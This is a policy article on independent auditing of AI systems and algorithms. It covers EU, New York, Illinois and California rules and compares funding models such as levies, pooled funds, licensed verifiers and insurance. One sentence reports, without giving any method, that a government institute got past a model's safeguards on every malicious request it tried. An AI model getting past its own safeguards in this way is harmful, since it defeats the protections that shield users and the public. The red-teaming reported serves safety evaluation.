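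The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although, unlike a harmonised standard, it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Its safety and security chapter commits developers to having qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own testing. Developers must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, and need their permission to store or analyse the test questions and answers.

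Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a developer can skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. For example, a developer might release a cheaper model that scores no higher than the old one on tests of dangerous biological knowledge. If the developer foresees no new danger and knows of no other difference that would increase the risk, no outsider has to check the new model for biological risks. The developer makes this comparison itself, so an error in its tests could remove the outside check that might have caught the error.

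The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators might turn down the work because the developer offers too little access or insists on approving their reports. The developer has to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, which could ask what terms the developer offered.

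By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can show compliance in other ways. Developers that sign choose their own evaluators, though they have to explain the choice to the AI Office.

### When the Commission sends its own experts

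Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

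These experts have a legal power that METR lacks, so a developer can't end their access in response to an unwelcome report. But the AI Office doesn't have to evaluate every model, and Article 92 doesn't guarantee a check before release. How much the power deters developers will depend on how often the office uses it and whether it can recruit people with the right skills.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over the AI systems it supervises. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records, question staff and appoint outside experts and auditors. It can also recover its costs from a company that has not complied. This gives the Office some financial reason to find fault, whereas an auditor paid by its client is tempted to overlook it. But any fines go to the EU's general budget, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

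### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the company meets its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI systems built into these services, so the quality of the audits now matters for AI too.

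The DSA's independence rules are stricter than the AI Act's in some ways and weaker in others:

| | Notified body under the AI Act | Auditor under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Official designation | Required | Not required |
| Other services | No consultancy that could conflict with its independence | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit |
| Fee that depends on the result | No explicit ban in Article 31 | Banned |
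| Longest period with one client | No limit | Ten consecutive years |
| Publication | No duty to publish the full assessment | The platform publishes the report, but may remove confidential information |

The first DSA audit reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. EY also audits the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The DSA allows this because a financial audit isn't a service related to the matters under review. But a harsh DSA report could put EY's other fees from these clients at risk.

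Many of the overall opinions in that first round were nevertheless negative. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a client-paid auditor will always approve its client, because auditors reach a separate conclusion on each duty and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor could be strict about a clear breach, such as missing information in an advertising database, and lenient about whether a platform has done enough to protect teenagers' mental health. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that bias is most likely in doubtful cases like the second.

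Platforms can also influence the standard they have to meet. The Commission's 2023 audit rules require a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor doesn't have to accept them, but where the law is vague and no other benchmark exists, they are a convenient starting point.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a small number of very large platforms would have power over the auditors competing for their business. Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann feared in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms, with their standard procedures, tight timetables and subcontractors, would crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms.

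Some auditors in the first round also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They had a reasonable motive, since a private opinion could interfere with a legal case, but readers got no independent verdict on some of the practices that worried the regulator most.

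## What do American laws and pledges ask of AI auditors?

New York City had been requiring employers to publish audits of their hiring software for more than a year when the first Digital Services Act audits came out in late 2024. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts people for a job or a promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants in the city that it uses the software.

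Auditors measure bias with an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and relies on publicity instead. The hope is that applicants will avoid employers with biased software, and that employers will then look for something better.

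### Why nobody could count the offenders

In autumn 2023, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

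The other employers may have complied with the law, which covers software only if it replaces or "substantially assists" a human decision. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it override other conclusions. So if two employers use identical software, it's possible that only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

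An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but not those that should have complied and didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another said that it used such software elsewhere but had refrained from using it for jobs in New York.

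### Honest audits and a misleading record

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who did these audits, who said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and find ratios below 0.8 in 40 of them. If employers publish all 60 good results and only two of the bad ones, 97% of the published audits will show no ratio below 0.8, even though every auditor told the truth. *Null Compliance* can't prove that this happened, but one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it.

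Employers had a reason to hide bad results, because a published audit with a low ratio could help a regulator or rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Auditors had little need to be lenient, since a client who disliked a report could leave it unpublished.

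Some of the audits were also poor evidence. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

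Many audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found that including those applicants could often have pushed a tool's ratio below 0.8. For example, a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 50 women whose sex nobody recorded, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.6.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that better data was hard to get. The law puts duties on employers, but most employers rent their software from a vendor, which holds much of the data and has no duty to share it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. One auditor pointed out that there is so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the records that gave the best results.

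The auditors also disagreed about what made an auditor independent. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but it doesn't require them to be licensed. Some auditors advised their clients on how to fix problems, while others thought that giving such advice disqualified an auditor. Two said that advisory work paid better than audits. A few early audits came from another department of the employer's own company, on the theory that a separate department was independent enough.

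### Seventeen possible breaches, or one

New York City's consumer protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know about, and *Null Compliance* found no sign that anyone had complained in the law's first months.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the department's enforcement ineffective. His review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one. According to a newsletter from his office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their software nor an audit.

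As in Gujarat, a second look at the same companies gave a very different result. But the 17 cases are only potential breaches, because an outsider who finds no audit still has to show that the employer was required to have one. A public register of every employer that uses such software, including those that consider themselves exempt, would have made the law much easier to enforce.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

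In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

Developers have less freedom than New York's employers to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 2027 these companies must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but outsiders can seldom check how many calculations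 went into a model. A company near that threshold could therefore still decide not to file without anyone noticing.

Each listed developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. An independent auditor does the checking, but the developer still writes most of the standard it is checked against. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The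 auditor checks whether the developer has such a framework, follows it and publishes the required reports about its models.

Suppose a developer promises extra protections for any model that can guide a complete novice through every step of making a biological weapon. A model that can guide a biology graduate but not a novice wouldn't trigger the promise. An auditor could find that the developer had followed its framework, and the public would still be in danger. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same problem because it lets a company set many of its own targets.

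The section that auditors have to check also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its new model poses very little risk, an auditor arguably has to ask whether the evidence supports the announcement. The clause exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer with weak evidence could often defend itself. But an auditor would still have a legal basis for examining the developer's reasoning.

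The audit doesn't directly cover the Act's duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the Act. Auditors will still see part of the incident process, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

### Who can be the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and no state body has to approve the auditor. Neither company can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models.

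The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares and loans presumably count, but it's less clear whether commercial ties do. A court might decide that Accenture's business ties to Anthropic, for example, give Accenture a financial interest, or that only ownership counts. The Act requires the report to disclose individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but doesn't expressly bar a person with a conflict from working on the audit.

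The Act lacks several rules that are common in financial auditing. It doesn't specifically ban auditors from selling the developer consulting services, limit how many years an auditor may stay, or require a waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs at the developer. The ban on result-dependent fees removes the crudest form of pressure, but the developer can still make q in the honesty condition, the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, as high as it wants.

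The duty to publish may increase that pressure. A New York employer could withhold a bad audit, so it had little reason to replace the auditor, but an Illinois developer has to publish. Because the state can also fine the developer for breaking its own framework, an adverse report is bad publicity and evidence for a lawsuit, which gives the developer more to gain from finding a lenient auditor. Compulsory publication is still better than a public record of only favourable audits, but it makes the auditor's independence more important.

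### What the auditor can see, and what the state can

Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. METR has no such right under its voluntary agreements. But the Act doesn't mention testing the developer's models, so an auditor that wanted to run its own tests would have to argue that it couldn't judge compliance without them.

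Developers may also impose security conditions, such as making auditors read documents on the company's premises and stopping them from taking notes or keeping copies. These conditions could prevent leaks of dangerous or valuable information. But if an auditor can't keep copies, nobody can later check its conclusions against the evidence. American inspectors do this for financial audits by reviewing the auditors' working papers. A developer could protect its information and still allow such checks by storing a complete set of the evidence on its own premises and letting a second auditor examine it there, but the Act doesn't require this.

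The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the rules, the developer's explanation for them, the quality of the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor saw. The lead auditor signs it. The developer then publishes a summary and a copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets, legally protected information, and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

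The audit provisions don't give state officials a right to demand more than the redacted report that the public sees. The developer sends that version to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and if they ask for access, the Act entitles them to the report "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some. It might get one in a lawsuit or from a developer that volunteers it.

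Officials see the same redacted report as the public, which is a serious weakness. If a report criticises the way a developer tests for biological risks, the developer can argue that the details would endanger the public and remove them. Officials would then have to judge whether the removal was justified without seeing what was removed. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so the evidence should at least survive for an investigation. Letting a few cleared officials read the full report would solve most of the problem without publishing anything dangerous.

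### Penalties for the developer, not the auditor

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. The smallest companies it covers have $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of that. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual revenue.

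The Act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor that signs a false report faces no fine under the Act, although it might face a claim under other laws. The Act therefore adds little to L, the auditor's loss if someone exposes a false clean report. It does a little more to raise p, the chance of exposure, because rivals, journalists and employees can compare the published report with what they know. Employees who assess safety risks can report violations to the state without retaliation, and they are probably best placed to notice a careless audit.

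Illinois can also let developers comply with a federal law instead of the state's, if the federal law requires outside audits and incident reports that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal law that only required developers to publish their own reports wouldn't qualify.

### California regulates the auditors

California enacted two laws in September 2026 that place most of their duties on auditors. The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of a company's AI controls for compliance with state law without registering.

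Registering takes little more than paying a fee and supplying information, such as the standards the auditor uses and any accreditation it holds. The auditor doesn't have to pass an exam, and the state must announce that registration isn't an endorsement. The registry is still useful because the public can report misconduct through it and the state can remove an auditor, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

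CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law and its earlier drafts, which barred an auditor from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted law only forbids the people doing an audit from seeking, discussing or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part, so an auditor could apply there soon after signing a favourable report.

A waiting period would make auditors harder to find, since few people can do this work and some would turn it down if doing it closed off jobs at the leading developers for a year. But the enacted rule leaves much of the danger in place, because an auditor who hopes for a job with the developer has a reason to be friendly during the audit, even if no one mentions the job until the audit is over.

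The law did keep a 12-month rule for people moving in the opposite direction, from developer to auditor. An auditor can't assign someone to audit a company where they worked in the past year if their job there involved material responsibility for, or participation in, what the audit covers. Earlier drafts barred anyone the company had employed during that time. The narrower version lets an audit firm assign a developer's former accountant to examine that developer's model testing, which seems a reasonable compromise when expertise is scarce.

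Registered auditors also can't audit their own work. If a firm designed a developer's system for monitoring its models, it can't later judge that system. Under the law, though, auditors are expected to suggest fixes for the faults they find, where appropriate, so an auditor that returns a year later may be assessing a fix it recommended. The law probably allows this, because recommending a fix isn't the same as designing or running it, but an auditor may be reluctant to report that its own advice failed. New York's auditors disagreed about this same question.

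One of AB 1405's best provisions requires the audit report to list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If a developer withheld its training records, the report would have to include that fact. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years, which would help a later investigator. They also must not stop their employees from reporting violations to the authorities.

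Licensed accountants have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards, which include rules on independence and competence. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. The board has long experience of judging whether an accountant was independent, but may find it harder to judge whether an accountant understood a test for deceptive behaviour in a model. Large accounting firms could also gain an advantage over specialist laboratories because they already follow the professional rules.

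AB 1405 doesn't require any company to have an audit. Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York State has an audit requirement like Illinois's. Until another law creates one, the registry will mainly govern voluntary audits. It could also cover some Illinois audits, if a developer uses a single audit to check its compliance with California's and Illinois's similar laws on frontier AI.

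### How a legal shield became a piece of evidence

The second law, SB 813, lets California designate auditors as independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. They must stay free of those companies' control, and the agency must write procedures for suspending or removing them over conflicts of interest, poor records or false statements.

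Much of the argument over the bill was about how far a certificate would protect a developer in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how that protection changed between drafts. At first, a developer whose certified model injured someone would have had a defence against liability. A later version only presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and let the victim try to prove otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed an approved standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

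The final version of SB 813 is better for auditors' incentives. If a certificate protected a developer from a $500 million lawsuit, the developer would pay a great deal for one and care little about the certifier's reputation, as long as the state still recognised the certifier. Regulators' reliance on credit ratings may have created a similar demand for ratings. A certificate that a jury can question is worth more if it comes from a strict auditor. But developers now have less reason to volunteer for an assessment, and the bill does not require anyone to hire a designated organisation in order to develop or sell AI in California.

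### The promise to the White House

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The six companies that made the voluntary White House pledge are due to hire their auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026, and can meet that deadline by signing contracts on the last day.

A company could keep the promise by hiring an auditor who spends two weeks reading policies or one who spends six months examining models and interviewing staff. The promise also doesn't define "external auditor." An embedded evaluator such as Accenture could test models without giving a formal opinion on the company's practices.

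Apollo had already started work when it complained about OpenAI, so hiring an auditor doesn't settle the scope of the audit. If the companies publish the contracts, readers will learn more from them than from the auditors' names. The most useful terms to disclose would be what the auditor may examine, who can change its report, and what happens if the company ends the work early.

The table compares the pledge with the four laws. "Company" means the employer in New York and the assessed company elsewhere.

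| | New York City Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Company | Company | Company | Company, if it wants a state-designated auditor | Company |
| Who pays | Company | Company; fee can't depend on the result | Usually the company; reasonable fees allowed | Company, at market rates; fee can't depend on the result | No binding rule |
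| Conflict rules | No financial stake in the company or the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No ties that impair independence, no auditing own work, no job talks during the audit | State must set criteria by 2028 | No binding rule |
| Access | No duty on software vendors to share data | Materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security conditions | No right of access, but the report must list gaps | No right of access | No binding rule |
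| Publication | Summary on the company's website | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No duty to publish | Yearly report to the state on the auditor's methods and any changes in funding | No binding rule |
| Penalties | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, for the company | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation, for the company | Removal from the registry and referral to enforcement authorities, for the auditor | Suspension or loss of designation, for the auditor | None for breaking the pledge |

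## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Each of the six companies that made the White House pledge will choose its own auditor, agree a fee with it and decide whether to hire it again. The client-pays model gives the developer all three powers, though they are separate. A developer that chooses its auditor can avoid those known to be strict. If it also controls the fee, it can leave the auditor too little money for proper tests, as plants in Gujarat did. If it decides whether to rehire the auditor, it can punish an adverse report by hiring another one next time.

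A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the others. Suppose a law makes every developer pay a levy into a public fund, which pays a standard fee to whichever auditor the developer names. The developer can no longer negotiate the fee, but it can still drop the auditor after an adverse report. In the worked example for the honesty condition, honesty would therefore still cost the auditor $3 million on average.

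*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade. Most outside audits of algorithms get a middle grade because the auditor is a separate organisation but the assessed company pays it. The top grade requires someone other than the company to appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable access rights. Funding audits through a levy is not enough for the top grade, because a levy changes only who pays.

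| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the fee | Who decides whether it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer |
| Levy alone | Developer | Fund | Developer |
| Assignment | Public body | Public body | Public body |
| Pooled fund that selects assessors | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Government evaluation | Government | Government, through its budget | Government, if it has a legal right of access |
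| Philanthropy | Evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | Developer, through access |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | The market | Developer, while the licence lasts |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer and auditor | Insurer, but the developer may choose the insurer |

### Assignment by a public body

Under an assignment system, a public body keeps a list of qualified auditors. When an audit is due, the body excludes any auditor with a conflict of interest, picks one of the rest at random and sets the fee from a published scale. The developer pays the public body, which pays the auditor when the report arrives. Gujarat's reformed pollution audits work roughly like this, but a similar American plan for credit ratings never took effect.

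An auditor's findings then don't affect its chance of more work from that developer. In the honesty condition, q falls to about zero, so honesty costs the auditor nothing even if exposure is very unlikely. But an auditor that is sure of its share of the audits also has less reason to do good work. It can do the minimum and collect the fee, and a developer that wants to find its own faults can't replace it with a better auditor.

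This is a serious problem if officials can't tell good audits from bad. The public body could give more work to auditors whose results hold up when a second team repeats part of the audit. Developers could still hire anyone they liked for their own purposes, alongside the audit that others rely on.

### A fund that developers pay into

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, and this association became the first TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies do something similar without waiting for a disaster.

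Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million, to a shared fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. It would set eligibility requirements for assessors, such as a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security, and would select and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

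No developer could drop an assessor directly, but it could put the fund's income at risk by leaving. If five companies each pay $20 million and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial money. A law could solve much of this by making contributions compulsory, as US law does for the fees that support the body that inspects financial auditors.

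TÜV's later record is less encouraging. The firm that approved the breast implant maker PIP and the one that declared the Brumadinho dam stable both carried the TÜV name, but they were working for the companies they assessed.

### Governments and donors

Governments can also evaluate models themselves. With a legal right of access, a government institute could decide what to test, and test again whenever it wanted, without needing the developer's money or goodwill. Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that this would be enough, arguing in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to hire top engineers and that public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new testing tools.

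The UK AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample, since it got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious request it tried. A stronger objection may be that a government wanting its national AI companies to succeed could cut the institute's budget or ask it to be discreet. Even the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors and isn't funded by taxes, was nearly abolished in 2025.

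Donations have let METR refuse developers' money, but they can't give it a right to test anything. Koivula and Tlaie also consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a profession. Donors may have interests of their own. Brundage told Fortune that AVERI had received money from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies who would love to see more accountability. These donors probably know better than most where to look for problems, but they may also own shares in the companies. That possible conflict of interest matters less for AVERI, which doesn't conduct audits, than it would for an evaluator.

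Donors are most useful for work that no client would buy, such as inventing new tests or repeating a published audit.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. They describe how this could reduce the risk that people use frontier models to make biological weapons. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts licenses companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model would resist the most effective known attempts to get its help with making such weapons. Developers choose and pay their testing company, and can switch to another licensed one. The experts keep checking the testing companies and can revoke their licences.

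In theory, the testing companies compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency, because any that miss the government's target lose their licences. This could work for self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, since a government can count accidents and see which testing companies have clients with too many. It can't count biological attacks in the same way, so a company with easy tests might keep its licence for years.

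LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger, citing the rating agencies and the badly underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They reply that competitors would have a reason to expose a cheat, and that a government could concentrate on five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. But frontier AI may have about as many verifiers as developers, which would remove the second advantage. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers would probably be too few to sustain a competitive market.

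The FRONTIER Act, which reached the US House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. An essay in Fortune (2026) praises the bill because it would create a market that attracts engineers to the work. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which companies opt in, so a developer that dislikes every verifier can do without one. A government could instead keep the licences but assign verifiers to developers itself. Verifiers would still compete to some extent to qualify, but would no longer compete to please developers.

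### Compulsory insurance

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to insure itself against harming others, and the insurer would commission an assessment before setting the premium and conditions. If the model later caused a disaster for which the developer was liable, the insurer would pay, so an assessor that judged the developer too favorably would cost its own client, the insurer, money.

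*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the case in detail. Trout works for AIUC, which is behind the AIUC-1 standard and stands to gain from more AI insurance, but Trout openly discusses the ways insurance can fail.

The argument assumes that developers would otherwise take too little care. Like auditors, they can't lose more than they own, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit over a very large disaster. Competition for market share and overconfident founders make the problem worse. The assumption is plausible, but a liability insurer pays only when its client is liable. An essay in Noema points out that American victims generally have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that California's 2025 frontier AI law doesn't focus on liability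 for harm. An insurer that expects to win in court has less reason to pay for a strict audit, so Trout also wants clearer and stricter liability.

The insurer must also have enough at stake. Suppose an audit would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%. The audit would be worth $50 million a year to the public (0.1% × $50 billion). It would be worth only $2 million a year to an insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion, and $100,000 to one whose policy pays at most $100 million. Trout therefore recommends a few policies of about $2 billion or more, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons. The studies reviewed in the article support the idea that insurers give large risks more attention. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes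 increased it.

Insurers may not want to sell such large policies. AIG and other insurers have sought permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tech Policy Press. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover and charge about 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million.

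Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. They would put up money as security against a defined catastrophe, and the developer would pay them a regular return. Trout (2024) suggested that the government could instead be the insurer and charge developers for each large training run, based on independent experts' estimates of the risk.

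Pricing is harder still. Trout finds that insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they had already identified, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with those they had not thought about, such as the September 11 attacks and long pandemic lockdowns. AI poses some dangers of each kind. Insurers will also be slow to correct pricing mistakes from experience. If six developers each had a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of ten years without one would be 55%. If each had a 0.2% yearly chance, it would be 89%. An insurer would therefore learn little from ten years without a catastrophe about which price was right.

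Insurers can model how an accident might happen instead of waiting for claims, but they need information to do so. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. Trout replies that insurers can demand particular precautions, and can charge more for larger operations even if they can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Charging by size might discourage reckless growth, but it wouldn't replace an audit, whose purpose is to tell those companies apart.

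The last premise is that insurers won't compete by being lenient. Trout thinks they might, because insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little to win customers and collect data on losses. An insurer that pays for safety research may also lose the client it made safer to a cheaper rival. And a large developer could insure itself through a "captive", an insurance company that it owns. Trout would ban captives for this purpose and encourage a single insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. If the developers couldn't agree on one, the government could make insurance companies share the risk.

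A single specialised insurer has worked reasonably well in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on the results. A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since all would pay for one member's disaster. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) predicts a similar effect if the law makes frontier companies share liability. But if only three developers owned the mutual, the assessed companies would again have a say over their assessor, so a public body might have to appoint some of the mutual's directors.

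Even a strict insurer may not want the public to know what it finds, because an adverse audit can become evidence against its client. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information. Insurers have a reason to want accurate assessments because their own money is at risk, but a separate law would have to require publication.

### How to reward better tests

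Changing who hires an auditor doesn't guarantee that the auditor will invest in good tests. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) study how a government should reward AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whatever has worked for others.

In the model, good tests cost an auditor more and catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while cheap tests never catch one. Developers see which tests they face before they decide how careful to be. In the cases that matter most, they choose to be careful only when they face good tests.

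Suppose good tests cost an extra $1 million and the government offers $1.2 million for every unsafe developer an auditor catches. The government pays only for results, which discourages auditors from investing in good tests. Good tests deter developers from being unsafe, so an auditor who buys them catches nobody and loses $1 million. An auditor with cheap tests also catches nobody, but avoids that loss. Auditors learn to stop investing, and developers become careless again. A bounty also tempts auditors to exaggerate faults.

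Bova and colleagues would instead pay every auditor the $1.2 million and take it back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour that it should have found. An auditor with good tests then deters the developer, keeps the money and makes $200,000, while one with cheap tests lets a careless developer through, has to repay the money and ends up with nothing. Some auditors still become complacent when developers have been safe for a while. When even a fifth of the reward was a bounty, the system became unstable.

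In the model, a government regulator with equally good tests prevents more unsafe behaviour than private auditors do, but it also slows developers down when the risk is low. Private auditors stop investing if their tests don't deter anyone. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits needless regulation. The advantage is smaller if developers ignore the tests because the prize for finishing first is so large.

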